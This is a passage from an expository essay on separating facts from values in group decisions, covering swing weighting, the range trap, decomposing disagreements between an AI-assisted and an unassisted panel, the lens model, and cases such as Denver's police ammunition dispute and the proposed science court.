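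Many organisations that rely on expert judgement do not take this much care. Soares and colleagues cite a review of health modelling studies up to June 2021 that found 40 that used structured elicitation and 112 whose method the reviewers could not determine. In another review, 23 of 25 company submissions to the UK body that assesses new treatments used some form of expert elicitation, for 173 parameters in total. Only four of the appraisals gave specific details of the method.

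### Asking for weights

Swing weighting is the standard way to get weights that refer to stated ranges. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a UK government guide from 2024, describes the usual steps. Participants first pick the criterion whose swing from worst to best matters most and give that swing 100 points. They then score each of the other swings against it, so a swing that matters half as much gets 50. The analyst divides each score by the total to get weights that add up to 1.

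In the mosquito example, a facilitator could ask a panel member to imagine the worst level on both criteria, with no malaria deaths averted and ten native species lost. The panel member then chooses one criterion to improve to its best level, either averting 20,000 deaths or saving all ten species. Suppose she chooses the species and gives that swing 100 points, then gives the other swing 60. Her weights are 100/160 = 0.625 on species and 60/160 = 0.375 on deaths.

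A trade-off question makes the same judgement more concrete. Her answers imply that averting 20,000 deaths is worth 60% as much as saving ten species, or the same as saving six. The facilitator can ask whether she would really be indifferent between averting 20,000 deaths and saving six species. She may be shocked and reply that averting the deaths is worth at least as much as saving all ten species. If she settles on exactly ten, both weights become 0.5.

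If the probability of spread is 0.2, her first weights give release a score of 77.5 and waiting 81.25, so she should recommend waiting. Her revised weights give release 82 and waiting 75, so she should recommend release. An analyst who stopped after the first question would have recorded her values as favouring waiting.

These calculations assume that every death averted has the same value. To check this, the analyst can ask a participant which number of deaths averted lies halfway in value between none and 20,000. If she answers 10,000, a straight line is adequate for representing her values. If she answers 7,000, she values the first 7,000 as much as the remaining 13,000, and the analyst can ask for the midpoint of each part in turn to draw a curve. The Government Analysis Function recommends this technique because people only have to judge when two changes are equally valuable, without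 scoring them.

#### Comparing the computed ranking with a direct one

Weights are meant to explain a panel's choices, so an analyst should compare the ranking the weights produce with the ranking the panel would give without them. Suppose the panel is also considering a release on one island first, which would avert 14,000 deaths and cost one species. With equal weights and no risk of spread, release scores 90, the island plan 80 and waiting 75. If a member ranked the three options in the opposite order, her weights may be wrong, or she may be worried about the risk of spread, which these scores leave out. She may also object to any step that nobody can undo, which the table doesn't include as a criterion.

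The UK guide on options appraisal includes a "sense check" of this kind, in which the group considers whether the computed order fits their expectations. It is probably better to collect the direct rankings before anyone sees the scores, because people may accept a calculated answer out of politeness or fatigue. The analyst should also keep the original weights, because if panel members adjust their weights until the scores match the option they already preferred, the adjusted weights no longer independently explain that preference.

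The final step is a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the scores with different inputs to see whether the ranking changes. In the guide's illustration, option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5. Raising the weight on one criterion from 50% to 60%, and reducing two others to compensate, puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5, so the result seems to depend on values.

But the guide mistakenly gives C two different scores on the first criterion, 40 in an earlier table and 80 in both calculations. With a score of 40, C loses under both sets of weights, by 85 to 68.5 and by 82.5 to 75. So whether the new weights change the winner depends on one entry in the performance table. An analyst who varies the weights without checking the entries could easily mistake a factual error for a close question of values.

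### The range trap

Even careful swing weighting can make a factual disagreement look like a disagreement about values. Suppose two bodies are comparing policies on a new technology by their effects on income growth and on the risk of a catastrophe, both measured in percentage points. Both bodies value a one-point reduction in risk twice as much as one extra point of growth, and they agree that the policies' effects on growth span 20 points.

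They disagree only about how much the policies could change the risk. The assisted body thinks that the best and worst policies differ by 40 points of risk, while the unassisted body thinks they differ by 10. If the value of each point is constant, the value of a swing is the value of a point multiplied by the range:

| | Assisted body | Unassisted body |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the risk swing | 2 × 40 = 80 | 2 × 10 = 20 |
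| Value of the growth swing | 1 × 20 = 20 | 1 × 20 = 20 |
| Weight on risk | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Weight on growth | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Both bodies answered correctly, but someone who saw only the weights would conclude that the assisted body cares far more about catastrophe, and might suspect that the AI advisers had frightened it.

The mistake gets worse if an analyst moves the weights from one table to the other. Suppose she applies the unassisted body's weights of 0.5 and 0.5 to the assisted body's ranges. A point of risk then has a value of 0.5/40 = 0.0125, and a point of growth has a value of 0.5/20 = 0.025. This makes a point of risk half as valuable as a point of growth, although both bodies consider it twice as valuable.

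Identical weights can mislead in the same way. If both bodies had reported weights of 0.5 and 0.5 with these different ranges, they would still disagree fourfold about values, because the assisted body would value a point of risk at half a point of growth and the unassisted body would value it at two points.

The analyst can avoid this problem by fixing one range for each criterion before either body gives any weights. For example, the analyst could ask both bodies how much they would value reducing the risk by 40 points, supposing that a policy could do it. The unassisted body can answer even though it thinks no available policy comes close. Both bodies would then report 0.8 and 0.2, and their disagreement about what the policies can achieve would appear in the consequence table rather than in their weights.

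The Government Analysis Function calls a scale global if its limits do not depend on the options, and local if the best and worst options set them. A local scale is fine for one group with one list of options, but risky for comparing two groups, because they may have different lists or different estimates for the same list. Direct rating and the light-touch method in the options appraisal guide always produce local scales.

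An analyst who notices the problem only after collecting the weights can try to correct for it by dividing each weight by its range. In the example, this gives the assisted body 0.8/40 = 0.02 for risk and 0.2/20 = 0.01 for growth, recovering the correct ratio of two to one. The correction works only if people took the range fully into account when they gave their weights, which they often don't do.

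### How the questions shape the answers

In 1993, Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber reported an experiment in which they varied the range of an attribute and asked people how much weight to give it. The weight should have risen in proportion to the range, but people adjusted it too little. They seemed to rely partly on a general sense of how important the attribute was.

Suppose a member of one of the bodies gives risk and growth equal weights when the range is 10 points for risk and 20 for growth. If the range for risk widens to 40 points, she should change the weights to 0.8 and 0.2. If she gives only 0.6 and 0.4, dividing by the ranges yields 0.015 per point of risk and 0.02 per point of growth. She then appears to value a point of risk less than a point of growth, although her first answer implied that she valued it twice as much. Using the same ranges for every body from the start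 is therefore safer than correcting the weights afterwards.

*Acceptable Input*, an article on how decision analysis can guide public deliberation, proposes judging elicited values by whether they respond properly to the features of the decision. To test for the same failure here, the ministry could give some members of each panel a narrow range and others a wide one. If the average weights barely differed between the two ranges, the ministry would know that members were reporting how important each criterion sounds, and it should not draw much from a difference between the panels' weights.

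Weights also depend on how finely someone divides the criteria. Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt found in 1988 that people gave an objective more total weight when it appeared as several detailed attributes than when it appeared as one. Suppose a panel gives deaths and species 0.5 each. A facilitator then splits species into bees, butterflies and other insects, and their combined weight rises to 0.6. If the probability of spread is 0.2, the score for release falls from 82 to 78.4 and the score for waiting rises from 75 to 80. The panel now recommends waiting, although its members have no new information and care about insects as much as before.

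Splitting affects probabilities as well. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each one was to blame. With the full diagram, people attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". The researchers then left out several major causes, which should have raised that category to about 47%. People who saw the shorter diagram put it at 14%. A panel whose advisers list eight ways for the drive to spread may therefore give a higher probability of spread than a panel that thinks of two, even if the second panel would have thought of all eight with a little prompting.

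More fundamentally, people may have no settled weights to report. Gregory and colleagues note that people in unfamiliar situations often construct their preferences from what they learn during the process, instead of consulting existing ones. Few people have considered how many insect species are worth 20,000 lives, so the way an analyst asks can help determine the answer.

The psychologists Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic showed this in 1988 with two road safety programmes for a country where about 600 people a year died in traffic accidents. One programme would reduce deaths to 500 for $55 million a year, and the other would reduce them to 570 for $12 million. When people simply chose between the programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives.

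Other participants saw the same programmes with one of the four figures missing, and filled in the figure that would make the two equally good. Someone who thought the first programme would match the second if it cost $40 million must prefer the second when the first costs $55 million. By this measure, only 4% preferred the programme that saved more lives. People seem to give more weight to the most important criterion when they choose than when they match numbers.

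Perhaps neither answer reveals how much those people valued a life. A direct choice and a trade-off question can give different weights for the same person, and neither weight is obviously the correct one. The ministry should therefore use the same methods in the same order for both panels, and preferably more than one method. A difference between the panels means little if it is smaller than the difference between two methods used on the same people.

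This applies especially to the assisted body, whose AI advisers could easily conduct the elicitation themselves by putting the swing questions to each member, working out the implied trade-offs and pointing out contradictions. But if a human facilitator questioned the unassisted body, the two bodies' weights might differ because of who asked or how they phrased the questions. For example, the AI advisers might suggest a starting number or divide a criterion more finely. The ministry should have the same interviewer, human or software, question both bodies, and that interviewer should not also be an adviser.

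### A case with both kinds of numbers

In a project on brown bears in the Julian Alps, the same people supplied both probabilities and values. Mattsson, Arih and colleagues worked with a national park in Slovenia and a nature park across the border in Italy (*Evaluating a collaborative decision-analytic approach to inform conservation decision-making in transboundary regions*, 2019). The parks wanted to know how to allocate their resources over ten years to best satisfy everyone concerned about bears. According to *Promoting transboundary co-existence of large carnivores and humans*, a case study from the protected-area network EUROPARC, the project reduced an initial 20 concerns and wishes to three ultimate objectives.

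The analysts built a Bayesian decision network, a diagram of actions, outside influences and outcomes in which the probability of each outcome depends on the factors that lead to it. The network also contains a score for every combination of final outcomes, so a computer can calculate each option's expected score.

Eight stakeholder representatives and up to two experts supplied the numbers at a workshop. PANORAMA's *Modelling transboundary consequences and trade-offs* explains that each person first worked alone so that a few participants would not dominate the result. They estimated the percentage chance that each outside factor or objective would develop in a particular way. They also rated, from 0 to 100%, how satisfied they would be with each possible combination of outcomes on the three objectives. The participants then discussed their answers and agreed on one set of predictions and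 one set of satisfaction scores to represent the group's averages.

This method avoids the range trap because everyone rates the same fully described outcomes and nobody has to weight a criterion in the abstract. Unlike a simple weighted sum, it also allows the value of one outcome to depend on another. However, the number of combinations to rate grows quickly. Three objectives produce 8 combinations with two levels each and 27 with three levels each, so the analysts limited each variable to two or three categories.

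Griesberger, Kunz and colleagues (2024) faced the same burden when they designed a tool for managing deer and chamois in Austria, described in *Building a decision-support tool to inform sustainability approaches under complexity*. They considered asking users to rate every combination of outcomes. They also considered a quicker method, in which users rate how important each objective is and their answers are converted into utilities. The quicker method could bring back the range trap unless the question includes how far each objective might improve.

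In the bear project, the parks compared their existing allocation with a more ambitious one, which the analysts called optimistic. PANORAMA's *Determining & implementing transboundary resource allocation* reports that expected satisfaction was 11% greater with the optimistic allocation. Some participants objected that the workshop had represented farmers poorly, so the analysts recalculated using only the agricultural representative's numbers. Expected satisfaction was still 10% greater with the optimistic allocation.

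The existing allocation came out ahead only when the analysts used the individual answers most favourable to it for at least two of the three objectives. They also calculated the expected value of perfect information, which is how much better the parks could expect to do if research settled an uncertainty before they chose. Resolving all uncertainty about how well the management would work could raise expected satisfaction by at most 5%.

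In this project, the people with a stake in the decision also made predictions, although these roles are usually separate. A farmer who fears bears might both overestimate the damage they will do and give low satisfaction scores to outcomes with more bears. Because each person gave both sets of numbers, analysts can at least look for that pattern.

The test with the agricultural representative's numbers replaced the group's predictions and its satisfaction scores at the same time. It showed that the recommendation would stay the same, but not whether the representative disagreed with the group about bears or about what mattered. Those differences could have cancelled each other out. To separate them, the analysts would have had to combine the representative's predictions with the group's satisfaction scores, and then the group's predictions with the representative's scores.

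## Calculating how much of a divergence each source explains

Unlike the bear project's analysts, the ministry can swap the two bodies' beliefs and weights one at a time to see how much each contributes to the divergence, provided both bodies gave their weights over the same ranges.

### Deriving the split

Suppose a body is choosing between acting and waiting. For each criterion, the analyst subtracts the expected performance of waiting from the expected performance of acting. (To keep the numbers short, performance now runs from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100.) The weighted sum of these differences is the body's margin for acting over waiting. If this margin is above zero, the body should act.

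On one criterion, let w be the unassisted body's weight and d its performance difference, and let w′ and d′ be the assisted body's. The criterion then adds w′d′ − wd to the gap between the two margins. The analyst can get from wd to w′d′ by changing the belief first and the weight afterwards:

w′d′ − wd = w(d′ − d) + d′(w′ − w)

She can also change the weight first:

w′d′ − wd = w′(d′ − d) + d(w′ − w)

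The two lines give different answers, because one counts the difference in belief at the unassisted body's weight and the other counts it at the assisted body's. There is usually no reason to prefer either order, so she can average them:

w′d′ − wd = ½(w + w′)(d′ − d) + ½(d + d′)(w′ − w)

Adding this up over all the criteria splits the gap exactly into the differences in belief, multiplied by average weights, and the differences in weight, multiplied by average beliefs.

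The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published this formula in 1955 to compare death rates. One town may have a higher death rate than another because a larger share of its people are old, or because its death rate is higher at each age. The age groups' shares of the population, which add up to 1, take the place of the weights, and the death rate within each group takes the place of the performance difference. Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a related method for wage gaps in 1973, without knowing of her work or each other's. Many researchers now use the name Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, although Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that the methods coincide only under narrow conditions.

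In political science, Butler's *Insights from the Blinder–Oaxaca Decomposition on Polarization in the US Senate* uses the method to estimate how much of the Senate's growing polarization came from voters changing their positions and how much came from politicians responding to voters differently. Applying the formula to the beliefs and weights of deliberating panels is an adaptation rather than an established procedure.

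The adaptation avoids one weakness of the wage studies. Jann (2008) explains in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models* that the "unexplained" part of a wage gap is often used to measure discrimination, but it also includes the effect of everything the researchers failed to measure. The panels state both their beliefs and their weights, so neither part is a residual, although the table may still leave something out.

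### A worked example

Suppose the ministry now asks both panels whether to spray mosquito breeding pools this year or wait for a field trial. This time the unassisted panel recommends waiting and the assisted panel recommends spraying. A positive difference in the table means spraying does better than waiting.

| | Unassisted weight | Unassisted difference | Assisted weight | Assisted difference |
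|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria deaths averted | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Native insects kept | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Cost to the health service | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The unassisted body's margin is 0.12 − 0.20 + 0.02 = −0.06, so it waits. The assisted body's margin is 0.20 − 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.14, so it sprays. The gap between them is 0.20, which the formula splits as follows:

| | From beliefs | From weights |
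|---|---|---|
| Malaria deaths averted | 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.035 | 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045 |
| Native insects kept | 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.090 | −0.3 × −0.1 = 0.030 |
| Cost to the health service | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.125 | 0.075 |

Beliefs explain 62.5% of the gap and weights explain 37.5%. The disagreement about how much spraying would harm insects is the largest single entry, accounting for 45% of the gap.

Jann warns that in wage studies, the contributions of single predictors can depend on where a scale's zero is set. The margins between spraying and waiting don't have this problem, because moving the zero changes both scores by the same amount.

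### The swap test

The shares describe the size of the gap, but the ministry also wants to know what would change a recommendation. To find out, the analyst can recompute one body's margin with the other body's beliefs, and then with the other body's weights. (The name "swap test" is a convenience and not a standard term.)

| | Unassisted weights | Assisted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted beliefs | −0.06 (wait) | 0.02 (spray) |
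| Assisted beliefs | 0.07 (spray) | 0.14 (spray) |

The unassisted body would recommend spraying if it adopted either the beliefs or the weights of the assisted body, but the assisted body would recommend waiting only if it adopted both the beliefs and the weights of the unassisted body.

So a source that explains little more than a third of the gap can be enough to change a recommendation. The largest source may also not be enough. Suppose spraying were more expensive, and both bodies knew it. Their difference on cost would fall by the same amount, which would leave the gap and the shares exactly as they were but change the results of the swaps:

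| Agreed difference on cost | Unassisted margin | With assisted beliefs | With assisted weights | Assisted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.06 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| −0.2 | −0.12 | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| −0.4 | −0.16 | −0.03 | −0.08 | 0.04 |

In the middle row, only exchanging the beliefs would change the unassisted body's recommendation. In the bottom row, exchanging neither the beliefs nor the value weights would change it, even though beliefs still explain 62.5% of the gap.

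With only two options, the smaller source can never be the only one that brings a body round, because exchanging the larger source always moves the margin further towards the other body's. With a third option it can. Suppose the ministry could also spray half of the districts, and the panels considered only deaths and insects. The unassisted body puts 0.3 on deaths and 0.7 on insects, and the assisted body puts 0.6 and 0.4. The assisted body also believes that waiting would be terrible for insects, because frightened households would use harsher poisons of their own. The total scores might be:

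| | Unassisted body | With assisted beliefs | With assisted weights | Assisted body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spray everywhere | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Spray half | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Wait | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

The two bodies' margins for spraying everywhere over waiting differ by 0.94, of which beliefs explain 0.55 and weights 0.39. Yet if the unassisted body adopted the assisted body's beliefs, it would recommend spraying half of the districts, an option neither body had recommended. It would agree with the assisted body's recommendation only if it adopted that body's weights.

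The swap test is arithmetic and doesn't predict how people would react. It keeps a panel's weights fixed while its beliefs change, but people who learn that insects are safe may also start to care less about them. Opacic's *Disparity Analysis* similarly distinguishes describing a gap from asking how it would change if somebody intervened. A decomposition can support causal conclusions about interventions only under certain conditions, which *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) discusses. The ministry also can't conclude from the shares that the AI advisers caused the differences, since two panels without advisers would still differ somewhat because they contain different people.

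### The part that belongs to both sources

Starting from the unassisted body, swapping in the assisted body's beliefs moves the margin by 0.13, and swapping in its weights instead moves it by 0.08. These add up to 0.21, but the gap is 0.20. The difference of −0.01 is the interaction, which is the sum over the criteria of the difference in weight times the difference in belief. For deaths it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and for insects it is −0.1 × 0.2 = −0.02. The assisted body is more optimistic about insects but gives them less weight, so its optimism counts for less.

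In *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, Naszodi (2021) compares an interaction to a cup of instant coffee. The drink requires both powder and water, so it makes no sense to credit all of the pleasure to whichever was added last. Changing beliefs first and weights second makes this mistake, because it assigns the whole interaction to the weights. Naszodi would report the interaction as a separate item. Kitagawa's averages divide it equally, which makes little difference when the interaction is as small as −0.01.

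The interaction between two sources is sometimes large. Naszodi studied why the share of couples with the same level of education changed in five countries. In Romania between 1977 and 2011, changing preferences substantially reduced that share, and the interaction raised it by about as much. A researcher who counted the interaction as part of the effect of preferences would have concluded that preferences hardly mattered.

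The order can reverse the direction of an effect. Suppose the assisted body expects spraying to do 0.2 better on deaths than the unassisted body does, but 0.2 worse on insects. For a panel with weights of 0.3 on deaths and 0.5 on insects, this difference in beliefs changes the margin by 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04, which favours waiting. If the weights were 0.5 and 0.3, it would change the margin by 0.04 in favour of spraying. The average of the two effects is zero, so an analyst who reported only the average would tell the ministry that the panels' differing beliefs had no effect.

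Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, looked for such reversals in data on deaths among intensive-care patients. They compared men with women in 139 overlapping subsets of the patients to estimate how much of the mortality gap came from differences in the patients' condition on admission. When they switched the reference sex, at least one of the two components changed sign in 27 subsets with ordinary linear regression and in 76 with the most complex model they tried. Only 2 of the 27 reversals and 19 of the 76 were statistically significant at the 5% level, so most could have been noise.

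In one subset, men's mortality was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. Differences in condition on admission added 2.1 points to this gap when women were the reference but reduced it by 0.7 points when men were, though the second figure was not distinguishable from zero. Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both directions. To follow this recommendation, the ministry would publish all four margins from the swap test along with the average shares.

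An analysis should report the contributions in points as well as percentages. The two panels that recommended releasing the gene-drive mosquitoes for incompatible reasons had margins of 1.9 and 1.7 on the 0–100 scale, a gap of −0.2. The formula attributes −32.0 points to beliefs and +31.8 to weights. As percentages of the gap, these are 16,000% and −15,900%, which are useless, but the points show two large disagreements that nearly cancel.

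Weights and beliefs can also be correlated within a single panel. Suppose one member gives insects a weight of 0.8 and expects a difference of −0.6, while another gives them a weight of 0.2 and expects −0.2. Multiplying the average weight by the average difference gives 0.5 × −0.4 = −0.20. Multiplying each member's weight by that member's expected difference and then averaging gives −0.26, because the member who cares most about insects also expects the most harm. The analyst should calculate both versions and, if they differ much, split the gap member by member.

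### When only one body considered a criterion

The assisted body might have considered a fourth criterion, such as relations with the country downstream, that the unassisted body did not. Suppose it gives this criterion a weight of 0.2 and expects spraying to do 0.3 worse than waiting, which adds −0.06 to the divergence. The unassisted body has no belief to compare, so the split depends on the belief the analyst assigns to it. If she assumes that it would also have expected −0.3, all of the −0.06 counts as a difference in weights. If she assumes that it would have expected no effect, half of the −0.06 counts as a difference in beliefs.

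The best solution is to ask the unassisted body why it left the criterion out. If that isn't possible, the analyst can exclude the criterion from both shares and report it separately. She first compares the bodies on the three criteria they have in common, with each body's weights scaled to add up to 1. If the assisted body's scaled weights are still 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the gap on these criteria is still 0.20, with the same split.

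She then adds the fourth criterion, which has a fifth of the assisted body's total weight, so the margin becomes 0.8 × 0.14 + 0.2 × −0.3 = 0.052. The full gap is now 0.112, made up of 0.125 from beliefs, 0.075 from weights and −0.088 from the extra criterion. Without the scaling, the assisted body would seem to care less about deaths and insects, when it had only added another criterion.

### Carrying uncertainty into the shares

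Jann found it astonishing that most studies using the Blinder-Oaxaca method gave no standard errors. Researchers who did estimate them often treated the groups' characteristics as fixed, although these also come from samples. The same problem applies to the panels, because other citizens recruited in the same way would have given somewhat different beliefs and weights.

The simplest remedy is to draw many plausible sets of inputs at random and repeat the calculation for each one. Suppose that in both panels the differences on deaths and insects have standard errors of 0.1, and the weight on deaths has a standard error of 0.05. A draw that raises the weight on deaths lowers the weight on insects by the same amount, and the errors are otherwise independent. Beliefs then contribute 0.125, with a standard error of about 0.08, and weights contribute 0.075, with a standard error of about 0.05.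 Beliefs are the larger source in only about 70% of the draws, which is weak support for telling the public that the panels disagree mainly about facts.

Stochastic multi-criteria acceptability analysis uses draws like these to count how often each option comes first. These counts suit the swap test well because they help distinguish a recommendation that barely changes from one that changes decisively, whereas the simple test treats them the same.

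| | Draws in which spraying comes first |
|---|---|
| Unassisted body | 20% |
| Unassisted body with assisted weights | 61% |
| Unassisted body with assisted beliefs | 85% |
| Assisted body | 98% |

In the simple test, exchanging either beliefs or weights changed the unassisted body's recommendation. Across the draws, exchanging beliefs changes it fairly reliably, but exchanging weights changes it in only about half of them.

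Global sensitivity analysis instead identifies which inputs are responsible for the uncertainty in the result. It varies all the inputs together, rather than one at a time, and divides the variance of the result among them. For the unassisted body's margin, the forecast about insects accounts for about 50% of the variance, the weights for 32% and the forecast about deaths for 18%. About 1% comes from errors in weights and forecasts acting together. Asking more entomologists would therefore reduce the uncertainty in this panel's recommendation more than another round of questions about its weights would.

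If the analyst has each member's answers, she can estimate the standard errors instead of guessing them. She draws members from the panel at random, with replacement, until she has a new panel of the same size, then repeats the whole calculation. Quintero and colleagues did this 1,000 times for each comparison. With panels of 15 or 20 people, the ministry should expect wide intervals.

### Inconsistency as a third source

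The split assumes that each body applied its own beliefs and weights correctly when it made its recommendation. Psychologists can check this with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s. A person judges many cases from the same few pieces of information, or cues, and a researcher uses regression to find the weighted sum of cues that best reproduces her judgments, called her judgment policy. The multiple correlation, R, measures how closely her judgments follow this policy. As Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) explain, 1 − R² is the share of the variation in her judgments that the cues don't account for, which serves as a measure of her inconsistency.

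In 1965 Kenneth Hammond applied the model to disagreements between people. If two people judge the same cases, the correlation between their judgments is

r = G R₁R₂ + C √(1 − R₁²) √(1 − R₂²)

R₁ and R₂ measure how consistently each person applies their own policy. G is the correlation between the judgments that the two policies would produce if the people applied them perfectly, so it measures how similar the policies are. C is the correlation between the parts of their judgments that the policies don't explain, and researchers often assume it is zero. In that case, the judgments of two people who have the same policy (G = 1) and each apply it with R = 0.7 will correlate at only 0.49.

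*Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm* (Dhami and Olsson, 2008) describes experiments in which Hammond and his colleague Berndt Brehmer studied this. The researchers first trained two people separately to rely on the cues in different ways. They then had the pair work together on a new set of problems, without telling them that their training had differed. On each problem, both people stated a judgment, and if they disagreed, they talked until they could accept a joint answer. Each person then privately reconsidered their original judgment, and the researchers revealed the correct answer if there was one.

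Brehmer found that the two people's policies became more alike as they worked together, but their disagreement hardly shrank, because they also became less consistent. They abandoned their old policies faster than they learned to apply new ones. Dhami and Olsson give the direction of these results but not their size. Invented numbers can show how the two changes offset each other:

| | Similarity of policies (G) | Consistency of each person (R) | Agreement (r) |
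|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| After working together | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

By the end, an observer who heard only their judgments might think the pair still held opposing views. Hammond called such cases false disagreement. Conversely, people with different policies sometimes happen to agree because they apply those policies erratically.

Brehmer also found that people were less consistent, and therefore agreed less, when the cues predicted the answer poorly. This is a concern for a ministry whose panels are forecasting the spread of a gene drive. When the cues were correlated, people agreed more even though their policies stayed further apart. If every plan that saved lives also spared insects, two panels with very different weights could agree on all the plans.

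These results come mostly from pairs of people working on artificial tasks, though Brehmer reported in a 1976 review that many also held for real tasks. Few researchers followed them up. Dhami and Olsson found 126 later publications that cited Hammond's 1965 paper or Brehmer's review, but only 17 of these studied disagreement with the lens model. Over half of the 17 did not train people to hold different policies. One of the 17, by Holzworth in 1983, again found more agreement on more predictable tasks, and found no significant benefit from a mediator.

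The ministry could adapt the method by asking panel members to rate 40 hypothetical spraying plans. The plans should state outcomes, such as deaths averted and species lost, rather than litres of insecticide, so that the fitted weights mainly reflect values. A low R could still mean either that a member rates plans inconsistently or that she consistently follows a rule that a weighted sum fits badly, such as rejecting every plan that loses more than three species. Repeating ten of the plans later in the session would show whether she rates them the same way again.

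An easier check is to elicit each panel's beliefs and weights again after a week. If the unassisted body's margin moves from −0.06 to 0.01 with no new information, its recommendation reverses. That change of 0.07 is almost as large as the 0.075 that the panels' different weights contributed to the gap, so the ministry could not safely attribute that part of the gap to different values.

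## What happened when public disputes were split into facts and values

Kenneth Hammond, who applied the lens model to pairs of people who disagreed, also tried separating facts from values in a real political dispute over what ammunition the Denver police should carry.

### Denver's police bullets

In the mid-1970s the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-points, which expand when they hit someone. They argued that the old bullets too often failed to stop an armed attacker. Opponents, including civil liberties and minority groups, thought hollow-points would cause terrible wounds. The proposed *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974) would have banned them.

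Other American cities were having the same argument. *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*, a 1975 federal report from the National Institute of Law Enforcement and Criminal Justice, covers the main objections to the new bullets: they might wound people more severely, they might endanger bystanders, and the laws of war forbid soldiers to use expanding bullets.

In Denver each side brought in its own ballistics experts, and everyone argued about which bullet was best. In *Science, Values, and Human Judgment* (1976), Hammond and his colleague Leonard Adelman argued that this question mixed judgments of fact and value. Experts who recommended a bullet were also deciding how much a suspect's injuries should count, while politicians who did so were also guessing what the bullet would do to a human body.

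Hammond and Adelman had different people judge the values and the facts. They described each bullet by how well it stops an attacker, how badly it injures the person it hits and how much it threatens bystanders. Politicians, officials and members of the public judged hypothetical bullets described only by these three effects, and the analysts inferred how much weight each person gave each effect. Separately, experts in ballistics and medicine rated dozens of real bullets on the same effects, without recommending any of them. The analysts then combined the experts' ratings, weighting the three effects equally.

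The procedure selected a hollow-point bullet that had not been central to the argument. The experts rated it better at stopping attackers than the old ammunition, with no increase in the severity of injuries or the threat to bystanders. The city council approved it, and Hammond and Adelman reported that both sides accepted it.

Some invented scores show how this could happen. A higher score is better on every effect. The police give a weight of 0.6 to stopping and 0.2 each to injury and bystanders. The opponents give 0.2 to stopping, 0.5 to injury and 0.3 to bystanders.

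| | Stopping | Injury | Bystanders | Total with police weights | Total with opponents' weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old round-nosed bullet | 30 | 60 | 60 | 42 | 54 |
| Hollow-point the police wanted | 90 | 20 | 55 | 69 | 44.5 |
| Third bullet | 75 | 65 | 65 | 71 | 67 |

When only the first two bullets are available, the two sides cannot agree, because their weights lead them to choose different bullets. Both prefer the third bullet, although neither has changed its weights. The third bullet also does better than the old one on every effect, so it would be preferred to the old one under any weights.

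The Denver case is weaker evidence about resolving differences in values than it first appears. The experts' ratings showed that a bullet could have better stopping power without causing worse wounds, and a wider search found such a bullet. If every effective bullet had caused worse wounds, the council would still have known both sides' weights, but it would have had to choose between them.

The three effects also left out some concerns. An objection based on the laws of war is about what kind of weapon a government may use on its citizens, which a rating of wounds doesn't measure. The scores also covered only what happens after an officer fires. People who were mainly worried about how often the police shot at them might have cared more about the rules for opening fire than about the ammunition. The people who designed the procedure also wrote the published account of its success.

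### A referee for the power-line dispute

In 1967, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a more formal way of separating facts from values, which a US presidential advisory group developed in the mid-1970s under the name "science court". Scientists on opposite sides of a public controversy would argue the factual questions before a panel of scientist-judges from outside the dispute, and could cross-examine each other. The judges would publish their findings on the facts but leave policy to elected officials, without recommending any.

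Some scientists and officials wanted to try a science court. Critics feared that the judges' findings would carry too much authority, and many objected that nobody can separate facts from values. In 1977 Minnesota's governor, Rudy Perpich, offered one to farmers and utilities fighting over a high-voltage power line, but the two sides never agreed on its terms.

Before any hearing, the design required a referee to get a list of factual claims from each side and find out which ones the other side accepted. The sociologist Allan Mazur worried that hostile experts would supply claims so loaded that nobody could test them, so he tried out the referee's role on the power-line controversy in New York State. He later wrote up the results with two of the participants, Marino and Becker, in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (first published in 1979).

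Andrew Marino and Robert Becker worked at a veterans' hospital in Syracuse and had testified that the power lines' electromagnetic fields might harm people. Mazur wrote to them and to four experts who had argued that the fields were not hazardous. Besides the health question, farmers objected to utilities forcing them to sell land, and some opponents thought the lines would encourage nuclear power stations.

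Only Marino and Becker produced a list of factual claims. The first version had three:

- The fields can cause biological effects in people.
- The fields of high-voltage lines are likely to do so.
- Nobody can show that any such effect is harmless.

Most of the experts on the other side reasonably replied that these claims were vague and untestable. "Biological effects" covers almost anything that happens in a body, so a scientist would have to rule out every conceivable effect to refute the first claim. "Likely" has no threshold. Mazur, Marino and Becker compare this to a claim that drinking five gallons of apple juice a year harms people. A court could never fully reject that claim, so its report might cast doubt on apple juice for no good reason. They also cite a scientist's claim that supersonic aircraft would reduce ozone by "up to 20 percent", which would be true of even a tiny reduction.

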